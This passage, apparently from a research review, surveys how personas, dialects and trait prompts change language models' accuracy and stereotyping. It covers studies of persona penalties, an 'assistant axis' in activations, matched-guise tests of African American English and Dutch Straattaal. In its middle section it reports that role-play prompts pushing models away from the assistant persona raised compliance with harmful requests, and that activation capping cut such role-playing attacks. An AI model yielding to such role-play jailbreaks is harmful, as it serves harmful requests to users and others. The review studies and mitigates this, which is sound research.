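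Stronger models can keep their accuracy on school mathematics whatever the persona. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 personas of high, middle and low social status, and asked them 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly as every persona, though harder questions might still reveal a difference. Claude scored 95 per cent as the low-status personas and 91 per cent as the high-status ones, and a larger experiment with 45 personas and 54 questions confirmed the gap. Real students show the opposite pattern, with richer students doing better. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may have overcorrected.

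The same personas did change all three models' answers to questions about risk, college choice and how to spend a windfall. A model can express different preferences under different personas while solving equations equally well under all of them. The population view predicts roughly this combination, though the preferences may not match those of real groups.

### How much depends on the wording

Persona effects vary with how the prompt introduces the group. On programming problems, Gupta and colleagues found a 49 per cent gap between the Obama supporter and Trump supporter personas when they averaged over their three instructions, but a 72 per cent gap under one of them.

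In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine types of prompt, combining three ways of assigning a role with three ways of conveying the group. They assigned the role by addressing the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asking it to think of such a person, or staging an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about race and gender. They conveyed the group by describing it in ordinary words, listing it as a form would, or implying it with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Five open models then described themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender.

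The researchers measured stereotyping by looking for words that were significantly more common in a group's self-descriptions than in those of white or male personas. They also measured how much the descriptions varied within each group. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to produce the most uniform texts with the most distinctive words. Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 per cent of the Hispanic personas' texts were not, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other groups.

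Models stereotyped less when the prompt conveyed identity through an interview rather than a direct assignment, or through a name rather than an explicit label. One reason could be that a surname is weaker evidence of the group than a label, as Ms. Garcia need not be Hispanic. The name would then activate the group concept less, but the link between group and trait would be just as strong. Studies that compare names with labels should therefore check which group the model infers from each.

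Models are sensitive to wording, so their answers would vary somewhat between personas even if the groups made no difference. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured this background variation with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". They compared it with the variation across 162 personas, which included genders, sexual orientations and occupations. In all seven models and on all five datasets, answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, so random sensitivity to wording can't explain all of the variation between personas. But every paraphrase kept the model in its usual role, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra variation comes from the groups or from leaving that role.

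### What carries over to other tasks and models

A persona effect matters more if it persists from one task to the next. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, had five open models answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat, all under an assigned persona. They scored the surveys with the standard keys and had another model label the other texts, for example as happy or sad. Their measure of consistency is the entropy of the labels,

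$$H = -\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log n}$$

where *P*(*x*) is the share of responses with label *x* and *n* is the number of possible labels. If all the responses get the same label, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two labels it is 1, and a split of nine to one gives 0.47. When the persona specified the characteristic, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for political stance. The political personas were less consistent partly because many questions gave them no occasion to express a political opinion.

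Personas also showed consistent traits that the prompt had not assigned. When the prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B only an occupation, its personality scored 0.16, where lower means more consistent. Its personality was less consistent when the prompt specified one. Reusens and colleagues attribute these unassigned traits to stereotypes and to the models' defaults. Those defaults make the score hard to use as evidence of entanglement, because a model that sounds friendly and organised in every job will score close to 0 without linking any job to any trait.

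Applying an effect measured in one model to another is harder. Zhou and colleagues changed one persona attribute at a time and measured the effect in log odds. For example, if a model picks the riskier of two options with probability 0.6 as a risk-tolerant person and 0.4 as a risk-averse one, the effect is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.81. They measured the effects of 57 attributes in seven small open models, each before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Depending on the model, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before.

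Training did not change all the effects in the same way. In the model OLMo-3, the first stage of this training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. That would make sense if developers mainly suppress the biases they recognise, as Hofmann and colleagues argue, though this evidence comes from only one model.

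Zhou and colleagues then used the pattern they had found in one pair to predict how training had changed the effects in another. In 40 of 42 attempts, this was less accurate than multiplying every effect by a single number fitted to the new pair. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful, but changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country, often did not. Anyone who changes models should therefore measure persona effects again.

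In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a persona's gender and region made almost no difference to how its personality scores changed after it reflected on a life event. They created 100 personas from two genders, five world regions and ten personalities. Eleven models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, filled in a Big Five questionnaire as each persona, reflected on an event such as a divorce or a promotion, and filled in the questionnaire again. Their scores changed more than they did on a retest without an event.

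This null result covers only the change in scores between two questionnaires, so the experiment would miss a constant effect of gender. If being a woman raised a persona's agreeableness equally in both, subtracting the first score from the second would cancel the effect. Each prompt also described the persona's personality at length, which left the model less to infer from the group. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a group label affects everything a persona does.

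### Does any persona cost performance?

The odd results above, such as the atheist's low scores and the losses of white and American agents, may have little to do with the groups themselves. Developers train a chat model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Perhaps any persona reduces accuracy somewhat by moving the model away from that character.

A persona can lower a model's scores even when it names no group. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge after telling them things like "Your favorite color is green" or "Your name is Gustavo". Comparing the lowest-scoring name or colour on each task with no persona at all showed losses of almost 30 points. The effects were significant in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. Picking the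 lowest of twelve names exaggerates the typical harm, since some name will usually score below the baseline by chance, but an analysis of all the personas together also found a significant average loss for names and colours. Stereotypes about groups cannot explain the loss from colours, because a favourite colour doesn't hint at gender or ethnicity, as a name can.

Professional roles can also make models worse at following instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran tasks with and without roles that users had assigned in real conversations. In one example, a cardiologist writes a clinical guideline that must contain no commas. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the role lowered compliance with such rules by 17 to 30 points. A model that graded the answers rated the content as more expert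 with the role in seven of the eight. Cardiologists aren't stereotyped as incompetent, so the lost compliance must have another cause, perhaps that the role competes with the other instructions.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison between the effect of having any persona and the effect of having a particular one. The study tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, with no persona and as each of ten local people, such as a professor and a widow. Every persona lowered the score of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained on African data, by about five or six points, and raised that of Llama 3.1 8B by 8 to 13 points. Three models showed no significant effect. Within a single model, the best and worst personas differed by at most 4.7 points. This largest gap was between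 the professor and the widow, as a stereotype would predict, but it was small compared with the effect of having any persona. Since all ten personas came from the same region, the experiment provides little evidence about larger contrasts, such as those between ethnic groups.

The gains in Llama 3.1 8B show that a persona need not lower performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues likewise found that expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. In the experiment that started the debate, Gupta and colleagues put "Human" into the same instructions as their other personas, and ChatGPT-3.5 did as well as with no persona. The man, woman and white person personas caused no significant loss either. Being told to adopt an identity therefore did no harm by itself in that model, and it can't explain a difference between able-bodied and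 disabled personas, since both are identities.

"Human" is a weak control, however, because it gives the model almost nothing to act out. The explanation could still hold if the penalty depends on how far the persona is from the model's default character.

### Measuring the distance from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured that distance in the activations. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations while they answered 240 questions in each role. They also recorded activations while the models answered as the default assistant. Subtracting the mean activation for the roles from the mean for the default assistant gives a direction, *v*, that points towards the assistant.

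The evaluator, reviewer and consultant roles lie near the assistant's end, and the ghost, bard and hermit roles lie far from it. Steering the models away from the assistant made them take on roles more fully. When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was a language model developed in China, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

A model's position on this axis partly predicts harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next. The further the role had moved a model from the assistant, the more often it complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation (the correlation squared). The content of the role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

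It remains unclear whether distance also lowers accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested mathematics and general knowledge for a different purpose, to check the side effects of a method that keeps the model near the assistant. The method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum τ for the projection onto *v*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* has length 1 and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, and the rule adds 2 units of *v*. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the test scores. These results show that capping leaves a model's abilities intact, but not how a persona affects those abilities.

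A researcher could use the same tool to test the explanation directly, by capping a model while it answers as a disabled person and as an able-bodied person. If the gap in accuracy closed, distance from the assistant would be a likely cause. If the gap stayed, the model would have to be making some other inference from the disability. The researcher would also have to check that the capped model still played the persona, because capping might close the gap by making the model ignore its instructions.

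Even if the gap closed, the model could still be stereotyping. If "a physically disabled person" lay further from the assistant than "an able-bodied person", the reason might be that the model associates disabled people less with being competent and articulate, as the assistant is. The stereotype would then lower the score by increasing the distance. A study should therefore report each group's distance as well as its accuracy.

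### Controls for a persona study

Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance. Some had no run without a persona, and 15 had tested only OpenAI models. A run without a persona is necessary but, as the agent experiment shows, not enough. Separating the explanations takes several comparisons, each of which isolates one possible cause:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
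|---|---|
| "A helpful assistant" and paraphrases of it | Sensitivity to wording |
| No persona and "a human", in the same template | The cost of the persona instruction |
| "A human" and a person with a favourite colour | The cost of an irrelevant detail |
| A group and its counterpart, such as disabled and able-bodied | The effect of the group |
| A group with and without relevant expertise | Whether the ability is still there |

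Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly with no persona, 75 as someone whose favourite colour is green, 74 as an able-bodied person and 60 as a physically disabled person. Comparing the disabled persona with the able-bodied one attributes 14 lost points to disability. Comparing it with no persona would attribute 20, but the model also loses six of those points with the able-bodied persona, and five even with a detail as trivial as a favourite colour.

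Researchers should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, since the two may have different causes and remedies. They need to run the test repeatedly and try several wordings of the instruction, because one wording can produce a much larger gap than another. The questions must be hard enough that the model gets some wrong.

### Writing a persona prompt

Someone who wants accurate answers has little reason to mention a race, religion or disability in the persona. Even a name or a favourite colour can lower the score. If the task calls for a group identity, evidence from ChatGPT-3.5 suggests that adding the relevant profession is a better safeguard than a general warning against stereotypes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers. This instruction helped the two largest models they tested, with about 70 billion parameters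 each, but tended to make the smaller ones worse.

Expert roles are a reasonable choice when depth matters more than format. If the output must follow strict rules, for example because another program will read it, it is safer to leave out the role or check the output automatically.

When a writer wants the model to speak as a member of a group, as in a simulated interview, introducing the group through an interview format or a name is less likely to produce a caricature than writing "You are a Hispanic woman". It helps to run the same questions with a counterpart persona and a second wording, and to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

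## Does choosing a trait bring a group with it?

So far, the prompt has named a group and the model has supplied the traits. A prompt that names only a trait can also lead the model to supply a group. For example, if someone asks for a nervous character without mentioning gender, the model may nearly always make the character a woman.

The two links can differ in strength even for someone who reasons from accurate statistics. Suppose that 5 per cent of adults belong to some group, and that a trait occurs in 20 per cent of its members and 10 per cent of everyone else. Membership then doubles the chance of the trait. To go from trait to group, one multiplies the odds of membership by the same factor of two:

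$$\frac{P(\text{group}\mid\text{trait})}{P(\text{others}\mid\text{trait})} = \frac{P(\text{group})}{P(\text{others})}\times\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{group})}{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{others})}$$

The odds of membership rise from 5:95 to 10:95, so the chance rises from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. More than nine in ten people with the trait are still outside the group. If a group is small, even a true belief about its members justifies only a weak guess that someone with the trait belongs to it.

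A model can also compute the link from group to trait separately from the link from trait to group. A layer may add caution whenever "older person" is active without adding "older person" when caution rises. The cosine between the group and trait directions can't show which way the link runs, because it is the same in either order. To find out, researchers have to change the trait and see whether the group's representation changes.

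### People invented from personality scores

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, ran this test on five older models. They started with 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire of 24 yes-or-no questions. Two of its scales are neuroticism, which covers worry and changeable moods, and psychoticism, which psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. For each set of answers, the model wrote a realistic biography of the person and filled in a form with their age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, job, politics and location. The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for either neuroticism or psychoticism, and had the models create all the people again.

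Raising neuroticism had a moderate effect on the share of women. It rose from 88 to 98 per cent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22 to 30 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and from 26 to 30 per cent in GPT-4o, and stayed the same in the other two models. Women score higher than men on neuroticism in surveys, so the direction of the change is realistic.

Raising psychoticism had much larger effects in some models. The table gives the percentage of invented people in each category before and after the change. The last column gives the new people's psychoticism scores, out of 6, when the model answered the questionnaire again as each of them.

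| Model | LGBTQ+ | Non-binary | Progressive | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 → 94 | 29 → 89 | 35 → 98 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 → 99 | 3 → 97 | 9 → 76 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 37 → 70 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 16 → 39 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 65 → 99 | 2.8 |

In GPT-4o, the odds that an invented person was LGBTQ+ rose 37-fold, from 0.43 to 16. To justify that rise, the new answers would have to be 37 times as strong as the old ones as evidence that the person was LGBTQ+. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that the models treat these groups as pathological.

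However, the models were not given the word "psychoticism", only answers to six questions about debt, drugs, marriage, mistakes at work and following rules. From one set of answers, GPT-4o generated a heterosexual woman who writes for a living in Boston. Four of those answers were then changed, so that the person no longer worried about debt or mistakes, would try dangerous drugs and thought marriage was out of date. This time GPT-4o generated a non-binary artist in Portland, Oregon, who has never cheated or taken advantage of anyone. This person hardly seems antisocial. The model seems to link non-binary people with rejecting convention, which is still a stereotype but less damaging than linking them with aggression. Changing one answer at a time would show how much of the effect comes from the question about marriage.

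Different models link the same trait to different groups. The people that Llama 3.1 70B invented scored almost as high for psychoticism as GPT-4o's, but 94 per cent of them were men (up from 78) and 80 per cent were atheists (up from 2). All these models learned from web text, so if the link came only from that text, the models would probably agree more. Later training may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o made 29 per cent of its people non-binary even before the scores changed, far more than in any real population. Training for inclusiveness could have caused that, though this is a guess.

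It is hard to tell from the original answers who gave them. GPT-4o produced them while simulating a group of students, 79 per cent of them women. Given the same answers, GPT-3.5 invented a group that was 91 per cent women, and Llama 3.2 3B invented one with no women. The form also forced the models to guess, so these figures don't show how often a model would mention a character's sexuality in an ordinary story. Anyone who simulates a population from personality scores should take the demographics from real population figures instead of letting the model fill them in.

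### Does a kinder character treat groups more fairly?

A trait might also change how a model treats the groups it writes about. Developers could hope that a model with an agreeable or honest character would be less prejudiced. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Debiasing* using HEXACO, which describes personality with honesty-humility and five dimensions similar to the Big Five. They wrote 12 short character descriptions, one high and one low on each of the six dimensions, and had GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 act as each character.

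The models then took BBQ, a bias test with 11 categories, such as age, religion and physical appearance. Many of its questions go from a trait to a group. In one, a fat man and a slim man are waiting outside, and the model has to say which of them is too lazy to play sports. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that one can't tell. The score is

$$\text{bias} = 100\,(1-\text{accuracy})(2s-1)$$

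where *s* is the share of wrong answers that match the stereotype. For example, if a model gets 15 of 30 questions wrong, and 12 of those answers match the stereotype, it scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30. A score of 0 can mean either that the model made no mistakes or that its mistakes went equally in both directions.

Without a character, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 for gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70.0 for physical appearance and 46.7 for social class. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.0 for age, and Llama scored 86.7 for physical appearance. None of the characters lowered the scores consistently, and some raised them. Llama did worst when playing a person low in honesty-humility, with 100 for both physical appearance and social class and an average of 54.5 over all categories. The category scores are all multiples of 3.33, which suggests that each category had about 30 questions, so differences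 of a few points mean little.

Bias on BBQ thus stayed the same or grew. The evidence that it moves from one group to another comes from a second test, in which the models continued sentences from Wikipedia about people, political ideologies and religions. A program rated how positive each continuation was, from −1 to 1. Feng and colleagues then calculated the average difference between groups, because a character who is nicer about everyone is not necessarily fairer. These are some of the gaps for GPT-4o-mini:

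| Character | Gender | Race | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.152 | 0.178 | 0.076 |
| High emotionality | 0.201 | 0.075 | 0.242 | 0.180 |
| High honesty-humility | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.181 | 0.158 |
| High agreeableness | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.142 | 0.096 |

With high emotionality, the gap between races halved while the gap between religions more than doubled. With high honesty-humility, the racial gap shrank by 0.10 and the religious gap grew by 0.08. Because of this pattern, the researchers wrote that steering a model's personality redistributes bias without reducing it. High agreeableness fits this less well, since three of the four gaps shrank and the fourth grew only slightly. Feng and colleagues also cite work by Shuo Wang and others in which agreeable and honest characters reduced measured bias, although some of the apparent improvement came from flattery.

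Most of these changes are too uncertain to support either conclusion. The researchers measured 144 changes across the three models, and only a small minority were statistically significant. About seven would be expected to be significant by chance. When another language model rated a sample of the texts, it agreed with the program on whether a gap had grown or shrunk in only 54 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. Still, the evidence suggests that a short prompt asking for a pleasant character is not a dependable way to make a model fairer. A longer description or further training might have more effect.

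In a third test, the models assigned positive and negative words to one of two groups, such as the young and the old. A score of 1 means that every choice matched the stereotype. The three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93 when they weren't playing a character, and playing one of the 12 characters usually made no difference. These scores may overstate the strength of the bias, because the models had to pick a group for every word, and a slight preference could produce the same score as a strong one if it decided every choice.

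### Traits that come with other traits

A trait can also lead to a group through other traits. In the experiment with invented people, high psychoticism changed their jobs, politics and religion as well as their gender, as though the model had switched to a different type of person. Trait directions inside models also form clusters.

Some trait vectors in *PERSONA* are far from perpendicular even though they come from different Big Five dimensions. The cosine similarity is 0.751 between calm and dependable, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless. *PERSONA* attributes these values to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text, such as the beliefs that calm people are reliable and that sociable people neglect details.

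The effects on behaviour can be much smaller than the cosines suggest. The vectors for nervous and careless have a cosine of 0.601. Steering a model towards nervousness with a strength of 2 raised its nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The unintended increase in carelessness was 18 per cent of the increase in nervousness. Other traits barely affect each other. Varying the compassionate vector while holding the outgoing one constant changed extraversion by at most 1.2 points.

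The high cosines may have a cause other than stereotypes. Before any steering, the model scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, so both traits describe the default assistant, while nervous and careless are unlike it. The vectors may therefore share a component that points towards or away from the assistant, similar to the axis that Lu and colleagues measured. Removing that component and recalculating the cosines would test this explanation.

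Because trait vectors overlap, adding several to create a character with multiple traits has less predictable results. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* instead extracts one direction for the whole combination, then measures how much of it the single-trait directions explain.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model groups traits as people do. The human data came from a website where 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as similar if the same characters score high on both. For the model, Qwen 2.5-7B, the researchers extracted a direction for each of 385 traits, using a method close to the one for persona vectors, and calculated how similar the directions were.

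Each of 73,920 pairs of traits had two similarity values, one from people and one from the model. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.765. It was still 0.708 without the pairs that people treat as nearly synonymous, so the match is not due only to near-synonyms. The two main dimensions among the model's directions were competence and warmth, which together accounted for 59 per cent of the variation.

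Part of the match may come from the characters the model was told to play. For example, the researchers extracted the direction for cunning by telling the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, who is known for being cunning. The model could then also draw on everything else it had learned about him. On a smaller set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.775 with such names and 0.635 without them, so most of the match does not depend on the names.

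Geng and colleagues argue that the model has learned a structure in how people describe one another. If so, the model may also be stereotyping, because the ratings record impressions of fictional characters, and writers of fiction often rely on familiar types. If writers and audiences both believe that calm people are dependable, a model can reproduce that belief whether or not it is correct.

To check whether the belief is correct, we need data on how traits combine in real people. Feng and colleagues had models fill in a HEXACO questionnaire under various combinations of traits, then compared the correlations between traits with those in the answers of 500 people from five regions. Correlations from different samples of people agreed with each other at 0.56. DeepSeek-V3.2's correlations agreed with those of people at 0.43, and Llama-3.1-8B's at only 0.06.

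They also measured how the other five traits changed when a prompt changed one. When the prompt lowered a trait, the changes in the others broadly matched the corresponding differences among people, with cosines of about 0.55. When the prompt raised a trait, the cosines ranged from about 0 to −0.29. These results come from different models and from questionnaires, so they don't contradict the close match in Qwen's activations. But they suggest that models may have learned how people judge character better than how traits go together in real people.

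The map of 385 traits can't show where social groups belong on it, because Geng and colleagues left out scales for gender, age, nationality and religion. A link between two traits, such as calm and dependable, is not in itself a belief about any group. The researchers kept a related scale, from androgynous to gendered, but its similarities to other traits in the model had no relation to those in the human ratings (a correlation of −0.039), perhaps because people rated most characters near the middle of the scale. Adding directions for women, older people and other groups to the map would show which traits the model places closest to each.

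## Do hints of group membership change the traits a model ascribes?

The way people write may hint at their race or gender. To find out whether such hints affect the traits a model ascribes to them, researchers have to separate how people speak from what they say. Linguists have done this since the 1960s with the *matched guise* technique, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in 2024.

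### How matched guise probing works

The method starts with pairs of texts that mean the same thing. One text might be a tweet in African American English that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other a translation into Standard American English, with "am" in place of "be". The researcher inserts each text into a prompt that never mentions race, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and records the probability the model gives to next words like "lazy" or "brilliant".

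For each trait word *x*, the score is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{African American English text } i)}{p(x \mid \text{Standard American English text } i)}$$

A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with speakers of African American English. Using a ratio removes the effect of how common a word is, since a common adjective is more probable after both texts. Here is an example with two pairs of texts and invented probabilities:

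| Trait word | Pair | African American English | Standard American English | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.41 |
| lazy | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | −0.22 |
| brilliant | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | −0.69 |
| brilliant | 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0 |

The score for "lazy" is the average of 0.41 and −0.22, or about 0.09, so the word is typically about 10 per cent more likely after text in the dialect. "Brilliant" scores −0.35, meaning it is about 29 per cent less likely.

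### Results for African American English

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 2,019 pairs of tweets and several prompt wordings. They took the trait words from a series of studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933. The words that GPT-4 associated most strongly with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

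The associations with the dialect were closest to the stereotypes that Americans reported in 1933. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance is 0.16, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 survey and 0.23 against one from 2012.

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They associated speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor, economist and psychologist. The more prestigious the job, the weaker its association with African American English, though in GPT-3.5 this relationship was too weak to rule out chance. The models also judged defendants in imaginary trials, using tweets that had nothing to do with any crime. When a tweet was the only evidence, they preferred "convicted" to "acquitted" for 68.7 per cent of the texts in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those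 in Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with Standard American English.

Larger models predicted text in African American English better and expressed less open prejudice, but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers. Training on human feedback also mainly improved the traits models openly ascribed to Black people. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received such training, and rated the traits from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2. The average for traits openly ascribed to Black people rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the average for speakers of the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, also found that openly stated stereotypes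 were positive on average in two chatbots with safeguards and neutral in a model without them.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the gap arises because safeguards work only when the model detects that race is involved. Training Llama 3 70B to follow its developers' values cut its agreement with openly racist associations from 50 to 8 per cent. But when the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the same training raised the share of stereotyped matches from 64 to 91 per cent. Measurements inside a smaller version suggest that the trained model represented "black" as a colour.

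This test may reveal little about race if the model reads "black" as a colour, because the colour has bad associations of its own. The share of stereotyped matches stayed almost the same, at 94 per cent, when the test specified that the words meant colours. It fell to 38.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words. Dialect is a better test of hidden prejudice than a word with two meanings.

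### Newer models and side-by-side comparison

The models Hofmann and colleagues tested are now obsolete. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three gave the tweets in Standard American English higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most of the differences were small or moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time. When it was given both versions together, the differences generally grew, by 52 per cent on average in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants should therefore test it on rankings, because a test on single texts may understate the bias.

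The differences were largest for "articulation", "incoherence" and "unsophistication", and smallest for "determination". The prompts were about the tweets, not their authors, so the results may partly reflect a judgement of the writing. A low score for articulation is still unfair to a dialect with its own consistent grammar, but it is different from calling the speaker lazy.

In the side-by-side test, naming the dialects made the bias worse in two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues see a conflict with earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which openly mentioning race brought out positive traits. However, Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect rather than a race. Developers may have trained models to describe Black people favorably without doing the same for African American English.

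### Is the model just reacting to unfamiliar text?

A model may also respond oddly to a dialect because its training data contained little of it. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models for prejudice as they judged possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Besides the two American varieties, they used Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the variety with more prestige in Nigeria. Another language model translated the Nigerian texts, and two native speakers checked them.

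Negative words were more likely after African American English (average score 0.154) and Pidgin (0.123) than after Standard American English, and less likely after Nigerian Standard English (−0.167). These effects are small, only modestly larger than the effect of changing "the person who likes red" to "the person who likes blue".

Moreover, some opposite traits rose together. After Pidgin, "loud" scored 0.349 and "quiet" scored 0.327, whereas a stereotype should raise one and lower the other. Subtracting the average score for positive words from the average for negative ones removes any rise that all the words share:

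| Variety | Tenant | Neighbour | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.252 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.230 | −0.218 | −0.204 |

The prejudice against African American English remains, but most of the apparent prejudice against Pidgin disappears. Some associations with Pidgin are still striking. "Corrupt" became 68 per cent more likely for tenants, which matches a stereotype about Nigerians and fraud. "Foreign" became 135 per cent more likely for neighbours, though that may partly be a sensible guess about where the speaker comes from.

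Abdullah and Orji also measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. It averaged 46 for Nigerian Standard English, 71 for Standard American English, 195 for Pidgin and 243 for African American English. The correlation between perplexity and the scores for negative words was 0.92, which would be expected if unfamiliarity led models to judge a variety more negatively. But the correlation is based on only four points, one per variety, which is too few to rule out chance.

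The earlier experiments are evidence that unfamiliarity with the dialect does not fully explain the prejudice. Larger models predicted African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues also report that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English adequately explains their results.

### A street variety of Dutch

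Researchers have found similar associations outside English. Straattaal ("street language") is an informal variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from the languages of migrants, such as "doekoe" for money. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words and had them assign each word to one of two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one typical of people without. A score of 1 means every choice matched the stereotype, and 0 means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

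These scores show that most of the models link the words to a group. This partly reflects factual knowledge, since many of the words come from migrants' languages. A second task, closer to a test of traits, had the models rate both varieties from 0 to 100 on six scales, including social class and how positive or negative they seemed. Six of the models rated Straattaal 40 to 52 points lower in class, while 83 Dutch participants rated it 36 points lower. The participants also rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively overall, while no model's average gap exceeded 29 points.

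Qwen3-30B was the exception. On five of the six scales, its average ratings reversed the stereotype. It linked Straattaal to older people, women, a higher class and no migration background, and rated it more positively than standard Dutch. But some of the prompts told the models to answer as someone who speaks Straattaal. Oldenhof and colleagues think these prompts produced the reversal, because Qwen's other answers were roughly neutral. If they are right, the reversed ratings reflect the assigned persona rather than a stereotype the model applies without one.

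As in the American study, naming the variety strengthened the bias, raising the average score in the word task by 0.36. Oldenhof and colleagues cite work by Bui and others that found the same for German dialects. Hidden cues therefore do not always bring out worse traits than labels do, as the inheritance view would predict. Whether they do seems to depend on whether developers have trained the model to be careful with that label.

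They also warn against calling such associations "implicit". In psychology, the word refers to automatic thinking, but in language model research it often means only that the question was indirect. When 40 Dutch people did the word task, they gave perfectly stereotyped answers in 100 of 160 rounds, probably because they had noticed the pattern and were sorting the words deliberately.

### Stereotypes about things nearby

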